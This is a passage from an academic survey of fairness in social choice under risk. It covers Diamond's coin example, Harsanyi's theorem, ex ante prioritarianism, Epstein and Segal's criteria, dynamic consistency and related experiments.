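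Suppose, then, that unfairness is bad without being bad *for* anybody. The group could subtract a penalty D for unfairness from the total and leave A's and B's utilities alone. It would still prefer the coin and satisfy expected utility theory, but it would violate both Pareto principles. Take D = 0.3, and let the outright prospect give A 1.1 and B 0.1. The group values this at 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so it chooses the coin, which is worth 1. If the coin lands heads, A has 1 and B has 0. Both are worse off than under the option the group rejected, yet the group ranks this outcome higher, which violates ex post Pareto.

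Counting unfairness this way can conflict with ex ante Pareto. Suppose an official will follow a prejudice, but nobody knows whether it is against A or B. Each person has a half chance of being the favourite and gets an extra 0.1 either way, so each expects 0.6. Both prefer this to the coin, which gives each an expected 0.5. The group again subtracts 0.3 for unfairness and prefers the coin.

So Harsanyi's theorem yields Diamond's verdict only if unfairness lowers the utility of the person who suffers it. This objection seems to me the hardest of the three to answer, because choosing axioms or descriptions can't settle whether unnoticed unfairness makes a life worse.

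### Procedures as objects of preference

Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, also keeps Harsanyi's axioms but changes what people have preferences about. He thinks Harsanyi confused gambles with coin tosses that allocate a good, which resemble gambles but are used for fairness. On his view, we have no reason to expect the axioms for choosing among gambles to apply to these coin tosses.

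In Karni's model, people rank procedures, such as giving the good to A or tossing a coin for it. Independence applies only to lotteries that select a procedure, and for these lotteries Harsanyi's theorem again yields a weighted sum. But a person's utility for a procedure need not be proportional to their chance of winning under it.

Suppose a procedure gives the good to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p. Karni's example sets A's utility at √p and B's at √(1 − p). These utilities sum to 1 for the outright gift and about 1.41 for the fair coin, the highest total for any p, just as when the group itself applied square roots to expected utilities. A still prefers to get the good for certain, so A and B remain in conflict, but fairness is already part of their own preferences, whereas Epstein and Segal add it only when they aggregate.

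The model avoids the problem of impossible outcomes, since the toss belongs to the procedure and nobody has to imagine its result as certain. But it treats some lotteries with the same final chances as different. For example, a guaranteed fair coin toss gives A and B a half chance each, and so does a lottery that selects either "give it to A" or "give it to B", each with probability ½. Yet the lottery is worth only ½ to each of them, and 1 in total. Karni justifies this with a "veil of amnesia", under which people choose the lottery knowing that they will later forget it and remember only the procedure it selected, which will then look like favouritism. He compares this to the mother in Machina's example tossing her coin out of the children's sight and announcing only who gets the treat.

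The amnesia makes the model less helpful to Diamond than it first appears. The child who lost the hidden toss had the same chance as the other and just doesn't know it. If the mother explains what she did and both children believe her, the loser seems to have little left to complain about. Karni explains well why people want to see that a procedure is fair, but B in Diamond's example was supposed to benefit from the chance itself.

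### When a chance is worth more than its expected utility

Karni's square roots would also fit people who value having a chance but have no special interest in fairness. If a half chance of the good is worth v to each person, the ordinary sum is 2v for the coin toss and 1 for the outright gift, so it is higher for the coin toss whenever v is greater than ½. Under expected utility theory, v is exactly ½, as long as the outcomes are described without the chances.

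Rank-dependent utility theory, the best-known rival to expected utility theory, does not help. It lets people give a probability more or less weight than its size, and a cautious person might treat a probability p as if it were p². A half chance is then worth only ¼ to each person, so the coin scores ½ while an outright gift scores 1, and the group should give the good away outright to spare people the risk. A group can avoid this conclusion only if it is sufficiently averse to inequality. If it adds the square roots of these values, the coin scores √¼ + √¼ = 1, which only ties with the outright gift. Many people actually choose as if small chances counted for more than their probability and larger ones for less. A group that added up such values might hold a lottery among three patients who need the same kidney, but give something up to avoid a lottery between two.

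*Chance-sensitive utility theory* treats a chance as a good in its own right, with diminishing returns like most other goods. Going from no chance to a half chance can then be worth more than going from a half chance to certainty. If a half chance is worth 0.6, a coin toss that gives two people a half chance each scores 1.2. People's dislike of unknown odds is independent evidence for diminishing returns. Most people would rather bet on red with an urn that is half red and half black than with one that may be all red or all black. With the second urn, the chance of winning is either 1 or 0. If these are equally likely, the average value is ½, which is less than the 0.6 from a known half chance. Karni's comparison has the same structure, because a known half chance is again better than an even gamble between certainty and no chance.

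One remaining problem is that some people may not value chances in this way, or at all. A defender can say that having a chance is good for them whatever they prefer, but this claim is no easier to establish than the claim that unnoticed unfairness is bad for B. Another problem is that people may value chances differently. Suppose that a chance p is worth √p to Ann and p to Bob, and that both would benefit equally from the good. The total value of their chances is highest when Ann has a quarter chance and Bob has three quarters, at 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, compared with about 1.21 for a fair coin. A utilitarian can accept these unequal chances as no stranger than giving people different resources because they use them differently. But unequal chances conflict with Broome's theory, since Ann and Bob have equal claims.

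### Building chances into the group's judgment of outcomes

Another option is to leave individual utilities unchanged and let the *group's* judgment of an outcome depend on the chances people had. Marc Fleurbaey, Thibault Gajdos and Stéphane Zuber allowed this within an ex post approach in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015). They found that it widens the range of possible criteria but does not remove the conflict Harsanyi had exposed between rationality, the Pareto principle and priority for the worse off.

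Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment*, a set of workshop slides, continue this work with amounts of a resource in place of utilities. They allow the value of what happens in one state to depend on what would have happened in others, but only through each person's expected amount. Their first family of formulas starts from the *equally distributed equivalent*, the level which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal outcome. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, had based a criterion on this level. The new formulas then reduce it if people's expectations were unequal. With square roots, final amounts x_A and x_B, and expected amounts e_A and e_B, the adjusted level is

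[(√x_A + √x_B)/2]² × [(√(1 + e_A) + √(1 + e_B))/2]² / [1 + (e_A + e_B)/2].

The product of the last two factors is 1 when the expectations are equal and less than 1 otherwise. The second family leaves out this adjustment and gives more weight to the final amounts of people who had worse prospects.

The slides compare Diamond's two prospects with a shared toss, in which both people get 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Diamond ranks the coin above the outright gift because it gives equal chances, and Broome ranks the shared toss above the coin because it gives equal results. The table shows the two families' scores for all three prospects if we average the levels over the states. In the second family, each weight is proportional to 1/(1 + e), and the weights average 1.

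| Prospect | Heads (A, B) | Tails (A, B) | Sum with Broome's costs | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared toss | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coin | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 − u | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outright | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 − d | 0.24 | 0.11 |

All three methods can be consistent with both comparisons, but they give different weight to the missing chance. With these functions, the first family gives it almost none.

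The second family also supports compensating people for bad prospects. If A and B end up with the same amount but B had expected less, it favours a small transfer from A to B. This is surprising, since B has done better than expected.

Since the loss of fairness counts only in the group's judgment, Bardier and colleagues do not have to show that it makes B worse off. The drawback is that they require the Pareto principle only for prospects that give everyone equal shares in every state. They also concede that their fairness principles are too weak to single out any simple family of formulas, and that expected amounts may not capture everything that matters about people's prospects. Bardier (2026) lists the project as work in progress in a curriculum vitae updated in March, and Zuber's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), from April, does not mention it.

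## Fairness in people's chances: ex ante egalitarianism

A group can also favour Diamond's coin without changing anyone's utilities, by changing how it adds them up. It works out each person's expected utility, applies a function f to it, and sums the results:

V = f(U_A) + f(U_B) + …

The function f is increasing but strictly concave, so the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone who expects less. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, calls this rule ex-ante prioritarianism. It is the most common form of ex ante egalitarianism, the view that we should judge inequality by individuals' expected utilities. With the square root as f, the coin prospect scores about 1.41 and the outright prospect 1, as before. The rule satisfies ex ante Pareto, because if everyone expects more, every term in the sum goes up.

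Grant and colleagues derived a formula of this form for Harsanyi's impartial observer, but Mongin and Pivato regret that nobody has found a comparable foundation for it in the setting of the aggregation theorem. A group could also show aversion to unequal expectations by giving three times as much weight to whoever expects less, or by considering only the person who expects least. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) uses the second rule to decide where to put a public facility, where people are worse off the farther they are from it. Suppose A and B live one kilometre apart. If the facility goes next to A, the larger expected distance is one kilometre. If a coin toss decides whose home it goes next to, each expects a distance of half a kilometre, so the coin toss is better. But a site halfway between them is also half a kilometre from each, and the rule ranks it no higher than the coin toss.

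### What the criterion recommends

Some of the most persuasive cases are about risks of death. Stefánsson, in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, describes two people who are alike except that Ahmed has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the year and Bogart has about 67 per cent. We can raise either chance by ten percentage points. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, but Stefánsson thinks we should help Ahmed, whose claim is stronger because he is more likely to die. The sum of the square roots of their chances is also slightly higher if we help Ahmed (1.59) than if we help Bogart (1.58).

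The difference is much larger in his mining example. One trapped miner will certainly die unless we rescue him. If we do, he will have the same 98 per cent chance as his colleagues of avoiding a fatal accident at work. For the same money, we could instead raise the chances of 100 other miners from 98 to 98.98 per cent. Either way, we expect to save 0.98 of a life. The rescue adds √0.98, or about 0.99, to the sum of square roots, while the safety measures add only about 0.49. Many people and policymakers would rescue the trapped miner, though Stefánsson admits that philosophers are more divided.

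Economists who design methods for allocating indivisible goods often try to make chances fair because they cannot equalize results. *Rawlsian Assignments* (2022) studies housing cooperatives in Uruguay, whose members want to avoid giving some families their favourite apartment and others one they ranked very low. No assignment of whole apartments can generally prevent this, so the proposed method uses a lottery. It compares lotteries by the highest probability that anyone faces of getting the apartment they like least and, if these are equal, by the second-highest. The members were concerned about which apartments families would actually get, so fair chances are a substitute for the equal results they cannot have.

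In other settings, a concern for equal expectations may disappoint anyone who hoped it would mean more caution about climate change. Adler and Treich (2016) compare rules for dividing consumption between the present and a risky future. Under standard assumptions, ex ante prioritarianism always leads to more consumption now than utilitarianism does. A utilitarian planner saves extra because the future is risky, which can leave people in the future with the higher expected utility. An ex ante prioritarian planner gives priority to whoever has the lower expected utility, and so would move some of that consumption back to the present.

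### Epstein and Segal's theorem

Any strictly concave f yields Diamond's verdict, and so do many formulas that are not sums. Epstein and Segal narrowed the choice with a variation on Harsanyi's theorem. They kept his assumptions about individuals, along with strict Pareto, Pareto indifference and continuity. For the group's preferences, they weakened independence to an axiom called mixture symmetry and added another called randomization preference.

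- *Randomization preference*: if two lotteries are equally good for the group, but at least one person strictly prefers the first and at least one strictly prefers the second, then a fair coin toss between them is strictly better than either.
- *Mixture symmetry*: if lotteries p and q are equally good for the group, then a mixture that gives p with probability t and q with probability 1 − t is exactly as good as the mixture with these probabilities exchanged.

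Randomization preference generalizes Diamond's verdict and contradicts independence. It applies only when people's interests conflict, because tossing a coin between two options makes nothing fairer if nobody minds which one they get.

Mixture symmetry follows from independence, which makes every mixture of p and q as good as p when p and q are equally good. Epstein and Segal defend mixture symmetry on grounds of impartiality. A group that ranks p and q equally has judged that the claims of those who prefer p balance the claims of those who prefer q. If it then preferred a two-thirds chance of p to a two-thirds chance of q, it would be favouring one side. Given continuity and strict Pareto, the two axioms together amount to requiring that a fair coin be better than any other odds when p and q are equally good for the group but not for everyone in it.

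The theorem is that a group satisfies all these axioms exactly when it ranks prospects by a quadratic function of expected utilities with two further properties. For two people, the function has the form

W = αU_A + βU_B + γU_A² + δU_B² + εU_A U_B,

where the Greek letters are constants. The function must increase with each person's expected utility, and it must be *strictly quasi-concave*, which means that if two different pairs of expected utilities are equally good, the pair halfway between them is better.

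As in Harsanyi's proof, Pareto indifference implies that only expected utilities matter. Strict Pareto makes W increasing, and mixture symmetry restricts it to quadratic functions. Randomization preference requires W to be strictly quasi-concave, which excludes Harsanyi's weighted sum, the quadratic function with γ, δ and ε all zero.

Every quadratic function satisfies mixture symmetry. As the probability t of getting p rises from 0 to 1, each person's expected utility changes at a constant rate, so the graph of W against t is a parabola or a straight line. If the graph has the same height at both ends, it is symmetric about t = ½. Proving that *only* quadratic functions have this property everywhere is harder, and Epstein and Segal rely on a theorem they proved earlier with Chew Soo Hong.

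The sum of the square roots of people's expected utilities violates mixture symmetry. Let p give A 4 and B 1, and let q give A 9 and B 0. Both score 3. A three-quarters chance of p and a quarter chance of q gives expected utilities of 5.25 and 0.75, which score 3.16. Exchanging the probabilities gives 7.75 and 0.25, which score 3.28. Epstein and Segal would have to call this a bias towards A, who prefers q. But the sum treats both people alike, and the second mixture scores higher because q offers a larger total. Even if p and q are equally good, it is not obvious that the two mixtures must be too.

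Epstein and Segal reject a similar axiom for three lotteries, which would require that if p, q and r are equally good, we can exchange the probabilities of p and q in any mixture of the three. If r is the same lottery as q, this makes every mixture of p and q equally good, so a coin toss between them is no better than either one. They argue that adding r breaks the symmetry between p and q, which seems right, but it also shows that symmetry arguments need care. They acknowledge that any strictly quasi-concave function can express a concern for fair chances in practice. The case for quadratic functions in particular rests mainly on mixture symmetry, and someone who finds Diamond's example convincing could reasonably reject that axiom.

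### The product of two expected utilities

If utilities are positive and comparable, Epstein and Segal suggest a family of formulas that treats everyone alike. For two people it is

W = λ(U_A² + U_B²) + 2U_A U_B,

with λ at least 0 and less than 1. When λ reaches 1, the formula becomes (U_A + U_B)², which ranks prospects exactly as the unweighted sum does. The group's aversion to unequal expectations increases as λ falls. For λ = 0, we can drop the factor of 2, which leaves U_A × U_B.

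This product is the simplest of the quadratic criteria. The coin prospect scores ½ × ½ = 0.25, and the outright prospect scores 1 × 0 = 0. The product equals the square of the average expected utility minus the variance of the two people's expected utilities. Both prospects have an average of ½, but the variance is 0 for the coin prospect and 0.25 for the outright prospect.

Epstein and Segal assume that utilities are positive because zeros cause a problem. If B's expected utility is 0, the product is 0 whatever A's is, so giving A 1 ranks equally with giving A 100. This violates strict Pareto, although the weaker ex ante Pareto principle still holds when nobody's utility is negative. Any λ above 0 avoids the problem.

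Unlike the weighted sum, the product also requires us to know what counts as zero utility for each person. Multiplying all of B's utilities by ten makes every product ten times larger and leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding 1 to all of A's utilities can reverse the ranking. The coin then scores 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while giving the good to B outright scores 1 × 1 = 1. Sen noticed a similar requirement in Diamond's example, which is compelling only if we can compare how well off A and B are, not just how much each would gain.

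The mathematician John Nash had used the same product in his 1950 theory of bargaining. He proposed that two rational bargainers would choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without one. If both would get zero without an agreement, this product is U_A × U_B, and tossing a fair coin for Diamond's good maximizes it.

The difference between the two uses matters when one person has something to fall back on. Suppose that without an agreement A would get 0.4 and B nothing. If A has a probability p of winning the good, Nash's product is (p − 0.4)(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7. A gets a 70 per cent chance because A has less to lose if the talks fail. This is plausible as a prediction of what bargainers would agree to, but it is harder to accept as a rule for fairness, because A and B are supposed to have equal claims in Diamond's example. To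 use the product as an ex ante egalitarian criterion, we need to justify the choice of zero without appealing to bargaining strength.

### When every outcome is worse

The main objection to all these criteria is that they violate statewise dominance. We can see this by applying the sum of square roots first to people's expected utilities and then to their final utilities. The criterion ranks outcomes too, because an outcome that is certain is also a prospect.

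First, suppose that tossing the coin slightly lowers the winner's utility, to 0.98. In the second case, two people can each have 5 for certain or face a gamble that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing.

| Prospect | Heads (A, B) | Tails (A, B) | Expected utilities (A, B) | Score of the prospect | Score of each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Costly coin | 0.98, 0 | 0, 0.98 | 0.49, 0.49 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
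| Equal share | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Gamble | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 4.47 | 3.16 |

The costly coin scores 1.40 against the outright prospect's 1, yet its outcome is worse in both states. On heads, A gets 0.98 instead of 1, and B gets nothing either way. On tails, B gets 0.98 instead of A getting 1, which is worse because B would have to get 1 for the two outcomes to be equally good.

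The loss can be larger. With square roots, the coin flip still ranks higher as long as the winner gets more than ½, so the group would destroy almost half the value of the good to give B an equal chance. Under the product, the coin flip ranks higher if the winner gets anything at all, because giving the good outright scores 0. Epstein and Segal's other formulas allow only smaller losses. With λ = 0.9, the winner's utility must be above about 0.973 for the coin flip to rank higher. The violation shrinks as λ approaches 1 but disappears only when the criterion becomes utilitarian.

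A discussion of *ex ante prioritarianism and negative leaning utilitarianism* on the Effective Altruism Forum contains a starker example. A and B each have 100. One option gives A another 100 for certain. The other is a lottery that gives A an extra 50 with probability 0.4, gives B an extra 50 with probability 0.4, and otherwise changes nothing. Even the lottery's best result, 150 for one person and 100 for the other, is worse than the 200 and 100 that the first option guarantees. But B expects 120 from the lottery and only 100 from the first option, so a group that considers only the person with the lowest expectation will choose the lottery. The square root function is not concave enough to produce this result, but much more concave functions are.

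The gamble in the table is a numerical version of an example from Fleurbaey. In the example, the climate is about to change in one of two ways. Either people at high latitudes gain and those at low latitudes suffer, or the reverse. Both changes make the final distribution of well-being much worse. But if nobody knows which will happen, everyone's expected utility may be the same as before, and an ex ante egalitarian has to say that climate change is harmless, even though the same criterion ranks each possible result of the change far below the equal share. If we raise the winner's utility in the table to 10.2, each person's expected utility is 5.1, and the group must strictly prefer the gamble.

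To show why this is a problem, Fleurbaey imagines an adviser who knows the true state of the world and ranks final outcomes exactly as the group does. The group should take this adviser's advice. In the climate case, the group already knows that the adviser would recommend the equal share in either state. It seems irrational to ignore this advice merely because nobody has given it.

### Whether dominance leaves out how people were treated

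An ex ante egalitarian can reply that the argument begs the question, because it compares outcomes only by their utilities. If how people were treated is part of the outcome, the adviser who compares 0.98 with 1 ignores whether B had a chance.

Fleurbaey accepts the point about Diamond's example. His dominance conditions assume that the utilities contain everything relevant, including what would have happened in other states. If the coin is preferable, he says, then winning after a fair lottery must be better than winning without one, and the figures in the table are incomplete. Epstein and Segal also reject the idea that a group should judge a result without considering what else could have happened.

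This is a good answer in the case of the costly coin. The outright prospect gives B no chance, even though B's claim is as strong as A's, and it may be reasonable to accept a loss of 0.02 to correct that. There is some evidence that people value other people's chances. *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer* (Borah 2019) cites experiments in which one player controls an indivisible sum of money but can give another player a chance of winning it. Many did so, and the average chance they gave was about 0.1. However, they gave up some of their own chance without making the prize smaller for whoever won, and they did not come close to sharing the chance equally.

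The reply does not justify whatever sacrifice the formula requires. A group that gives up almost half the value of the good needs a reason to think that denying B a chance is that bad, and the square root is not such a reason. The reply also weakens the case for the formula, because a group that counts unfair treatment as part of the outcome, as Broome does, can agree with Diamond without using a concave function of expected utilities.

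In the climate case, the equal share treats nobody unfairly. A and B each expect 5 under either option, so their chances are equally good, and describing the outcomes more fully gives no reason to think worse of the equal share. Fleurbaey notes that even readers who think his utilities leave out fairness can accept his argument when the prospects are equally fair, as they are here.

One remaining reply is that unequal chances are bad but unequal results are not. Giving A 10 and B nothing for certain is then bad only because B had no chance. If the same result comes from a fair gamble, it is not unfair, and because the total is still 10, it is as good as the equal share. The gamble's outcomes are therefore no worse, and dominance is not violated. This view is consistent, but it implies that a climate that ruins half the world is no worse than one that leaves everybody at 5, so long as nobody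 could have known which half would be ruined. Most people who are drawn to Diamond's coin do not believe anything so strong. They want a lottery in his example because the good cannot be shared, whereas in this case it can be.

Stefánsson also argues for rejecting dominance for groups because it prevents a planner from properly respecting people's preferences. When the winner gets 10.2, both people prefer the gamble, but a planner who ranks outcomes by square roots and respects dominance has to refuse it. This argument defends the gamble better than any appeal to how people were treated, but it relies on unanimous preference rather than fairness. It also doesn't support the costly coin, since A would prefer to have the good outright.

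## Fairness over time: must the coin be tossed again?

An ex ante egalitarian ranks prospects by what each person can expect, but expectations change once the coin has landed. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the resulting difficulty by retelling Machina's 1989 example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She tosses a coin to decide who gets the treat, and Abby wins. Ben then argues that, by his mother's own preferences, she would do better to toss again.

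If the treat is worth 1 and going without is worth 0, the mother's choices look like this:

```
Mother
├─ gives the treat to Abby ............ Abby 1, Ben 0
├─ gives the treat to Ben ............. Abby 0, Ben 1
└─ tosses the coin
   ├─ heads (½): Mother chooses again
   │  ├─ gives the treat to Abby ...... Abby 1, Ben 0
   │  └─ tosses again ................. each expects ½
   └─ tails (½): Mother chooses again
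      ├─ gives the treat to Ben ....... Abby 0, Ben 1
      └─ tosses again ................. each expects ½
```

After heads, she can give the treat to Abby or toss again, the same options she had at the start. If she adds the square roots of the children's expected utilities, giving the treat to Abby scores 1 and another toss scores 1.41, so Ben is right that she should toss again. But the same comparison would favor another toss after every later toss, so she would never hand over the treat, as Epstein and Segal observe.

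The mother's second choice is inconsistent with her plan. Before the first toss, no plan was better than tossing once and giving the treat to the winner. She had allowed for everything she has learned since then, yet she now strictly prefers to do something else. If she tosses again only when Abby wins, Abby's chance from the start is a quarter and Ben's is three quarters, which scores only 1.37.

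Both children can lose from this. Suppose the treat is an ice cream, and a tenth of what remains melts during each toss. After the first toss, Abby would get 0.9. A second toss would leave 0.81 for the winner, so each child would expect about 0.41, but the score would rise from 0.95 to 1.27. The mother keeps tossing until almost no ice cream is left, although both children would have preferred her to stop after one toss.

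Andreoni and colleagues explain that the problem affects anyone who strictly prefers a coin toss to either certain result and considers only what can still happen. A utilitarian mother avoids it because she is indifferent about tossing at every stage, so she also had no reason to toss the first time.

### Chances already borne

Machina's mother answers, "sorry kid, you had your chance." She still judges her options by the chances the children had before the first toss. Decision theorists call a chooser like this *resolute*.

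Epstein and Segal turn her answer into a rule. Suppose a group had a probability α of facing lottery q, but q did not come up and the group must now choose between r and s. It should compare "q with probability α, otherwise r" with "q with probability α, otherwise s", as it would have done at the start, rather than compare r and s alone. Under independence both comparisons give the same answer, so a utilitarian can ignore q. For the mother after heads, α is ½ and q gives the treat to Ben. Giving Abby the treat keeps the original toss fair, while tossing again would leave Abby with only a quarter chance overall, so the mother gives it to Abby.

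The rule changes the weights on the two children. The simplest of Epstein and Segal's criteria is the product of expected utilities. Let a and b be Abby's and Ben's expected utilities from the mother's choice after heads. Measured from the start, Abby's expected utility is a/2 and Ben's is (1 + b)/2, so the mother should maximize a(1 + b). Giving the treat to Abby scores 1, tossing again scores 0.75, and giving it to Ben scores 0. Because a(1 + b) equals ab + a, the new criterion gives Abby more weight than the original product, ab. In general, a person gets less weight the better their prospects were in the branch that did not happen. The new criterion is still quadratic and still satisfies all of Epstein and Segal's axioms.

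Epstein and Segal find the rule compelling because it respects the process a group used to reach its decision, and because a group that kept reopening its draws would lose credibility. Machina had defended the same rule for individuals who violate independence, but Epstein and Segal think the case is much stronger for groups. That seems right, since a child who lost a toss can complain about how his mother treated him, while someone who lost a bet with herself has no such complaint.

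Another of their examples is less comfortable, because forgetting a past coin toss lowers what each person can expect. Two people need a single unit of health, which is worth 10, and there are also two units of money to divide. To either person, one unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3. Under the product, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. After the toss, dividing the money equally leaves the winner with 12 and the loser with 2, a product of 24. Giving all the money to the loser leaves the winner with 10 and the loser with 3, a product of 30, so a group that forgets the toss will do that. But if the loser always gets all the money, each person can expect only 6.5 before the toss.

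A group that remembers the toss keeps to the plan and divides the money equally. The loser is then in poor health and gets no extra money, because the toss might have gone better for them. "You had your chance" is easier to accept about the treat, because a second toss could only move the disappointment from one child to the other. With the money, the group could have made the two people less unequal by giving the loser more.

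### What the mother has to remember

To apply the rule, the mother must know what each child would have expected if the coin had landed differently, which can depend on what she would have done. Suppose she also had a treat to give last week, Abby won the toss for it, and the values of the two treats add together. Under the product, her decision today depends on whether she starts counting from last week or from today.

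- If she counts only today's treat, she should toss for it.
- If she counts from just after last week's toss, Abby already has 1. Giving Abby a chance p today scores (1 + p)(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0, so Ben should get the treat outright.
- If she counts from before last week's toss, she has to ask what she would be doing today if Ben had won it. If she would now be giving the treat to Abby as a consolation, she should give it to Ben. If she would be tossing a coin, she should toss one.

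Parents do all of these things, and none of the starting points is obviously right. Epstein and Segal's axioms leave the choice open, as they did with the lottery of birth.

A group may need less information than this suggests. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy (2019), in *On the fair division of a random object*, describe a manager who assigns incoming repair jobs to two workers, each of whom minds some jobs more than others. Sending every job to whoever minds it less keeps the total expected burden to 3, but 2.75 of this falls on one worker, who would bear only 2 if the manager tossed a coin for every job. A manager who knows how often each kind of job comes in can keep both workers to 2 or less, with a total of 3.19. A manager who knows only how burdensome each worker finds the average job can do the same with a total of 3.27. In both cases, the fair assignment of today's job depends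 on jobs that might have come in but did not, though knowing each worker's average burden can be enough to take them into account.

### A plan that is worse for everyone

Ex ante prioritarians can claim an advantage over people who apply a concave function to final utilities, because only the ex ante version always satisfies ex ante Pareto. Gustafsson argues that this advantage disappears when a group chooses after the uncertainty has resolved. The following case has the structure of his example but uses the numbers from the earlier gamble that pays the winner 10.2. A coin lands, everyone sees the result, and the group then chooses between an equal division and an unequal one that favours Alice on heads and Bob on tails.

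| Plan | Heads (Alice, Bob) | Tails (Alice, Bob) | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the equal share | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Always choose the unequal share | 10.2, 0 | 0, 10.2 | 5.1, 5.1 |

After heads, the sum of square roots is 4.47 for the equal share and only 3.19 for the unequal one. The group chooses the equal share, and does the same after tails, so it follows the first plan even though both Alice and Bob expected more from the second before the toss. This violates what Gustafsson calls the weak sequential ex ante Pareto principle, which says that a plan is not worth choosing if another feasible plan gives everybody a higher expected utility. He proves that, for every strictly concave function, some numbers produce this violation. A utilitarian group avoids it because it prefers a total of 10.2 to a total of 10 each time.

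One might object that the second plan is not feasible because the group knows it will not carry the plan out. Gustafsson answers that the group would fail to do so only because it follows ex ante prioritarianism, the theory being tested. One might also object that nobody can intend to do what they know they will not do. Gustafsson replies that forming such an intention may be irrational but is still possible.

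The more serious response is to be resolute, like Machina's mother. Evaluated before the toss, the second plan scores 2√5.1, about 4.52, so a resolute group would choose the unequal share whichever way the coin landed. Gustafsson has two objections. The first concerns the moment from which the group measures expectations. The start of the decision tree is arbitrary, because we could draw a larger tree that begins earlier. Starting from each agent's first choice does not help if Alice decides after heads and Bob after tails, since each would then choose the equal share. Starting from the beginning of time gives everyone the same reference point, but many people might never have existed, and it is doubtful that they had any expected well-being then.

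His second objection is that the resolute group abandons the idea that made prioritarianism attractive. After heads, no risk remains, and the group can either leave both people with 5 or give Alice 5.2 more and take everything from Bob. It knowingly chooses the second option because of what would have happened on tails.

One reply, based on Epstein and Segal's rule, is that Bob has no complaint after heads because he would have gained on tails. This is less convincing here than it was for the treat, because the equal share doesn't deny anyone a chance. As with the earlier gamble, the case for the second plan rests on what both people prefer beforehand, not on fairness.

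### Deciding before or after the uncertainty resolves

Forty years before Gustafsson's article, Myerson (1981) studied how timing affects social choices in general, in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. He considered rules that select one allocation of utilities from a set of available allocations. These sets are *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two available allocations is also available, and *comprehensive*, meaning that it is always possible to give people less.

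Suppose that a coin toss determines which of two sets of options a group will face. The group can wait for the result and then choose, or it can choose a plan for both cases beforehand and judge the plan by everyone's expected utilities. A rule satisfies *linearity* if both methods give each person the same expected utility. Myerson's first theorem is that any rule that satisfies linearity and Pareto optimality is utilitarian, in the sense that it maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities.

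The second theorem replaces linearity with *concavity*, under which nobody has lower expected utility if the group plans ahead than if it waits. Myerson also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that removing options the rule did not select does not change its selection. Together with Pareto optimality, these conditions imply that the rule is either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule here gives everyone the same utility, at the highest level available.

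An example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues illustrates the difference. Ann much prefers oranges to apples, and Bob much prefers apples to oranges. Tomorrow they will receive one fruit between them, equally likely to be an orange or an apple. A whole fruit is worth 10 to the person who prefers it and 2 to the other, and half a fruit is worth half as much.

| Option | Orange (Ann, Bob) | Apple (Ann, Bob) | Expected utilities |
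|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the fruit in half | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Give it to whoever prefers it | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

A utilitarian compares 6 with 10 both before and after the fruit arrives, and always gives the whole fruit to the person who prefers it. An egalitarian who looks at the worse-off person compares 3 with 5 beforehand and makes the same choice. Once the orange arrives, however, the egalitarian compares 1 with 0 and splits it. If the orange can be divided in any proportion, the egalitarian will give Ann only a sixth, since this leaves each person with about 1.67. By waiting, both then lose two thirds of what they could have expected.

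Ann and Bob agree under the egalitarian rule that the decision should come early, but they may disagree under the sum of square roots. Suppose that on heads there are 2 units to divide between them, and on tails there is a benefit of 2 that only Bob can receive. If the group waits, it divides the 2 units equally on heads, so Ann expects 0.5 and Bob expects 1.5. If it plans ahead, it gives Ann both units on heads because only Bob can benefit on tails, and each expects 1. Ann therefore prefers to plan ahead, while Bob prefers to wait.

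Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, reach a similar contrast from a simpler condition. If a group would choose the same option whichever way a coin lands, it should also choose that option before the toss. They prove that only the rule that maximizes the unweighted sum of utilities satisfies this condition together with anonymity, continuity, respect for unanimity and the requirement always to choose something. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off person fails the condition, since a group following this rule would cut the fruit whether it was the orange or the apple, but would not have planned to. The rule satisfies a different condition, in which the group judges an option beforehand by the lowest utility it could give each person, rather than by each person's expected utility. Cutting the fruit then gives each person 1 and the other option gives each 0, so the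 group would also choose beforehand to cut. An egalitarian can therefore be consistent over time by planning for the worst case, but this means ignoring the probabilities.

Myerson's first theorem does not settle what utilitarians should do when options tie, as they do in Diamond's example. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that, for two people, the rules that satisfy linearity and a weak form of Pareto optimality are exactly the utilitarian ones with "egalitarian tie-breaking".

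### What people do when the coin has landed

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people behave like Machina's mother. They ran experiments with 702 subjects at the University of California, San Diego. In each task, two poor Kenyan families shared twenty lottery tickets, and the family with the winning ticket received ten dollars through the charity GiveDirectly. A computer had already allocated ten tickets, often very unequally, and the subject allocated the other ten. The subjects saw photographs of the families but did not know which was which, so they had no reason to favour either.

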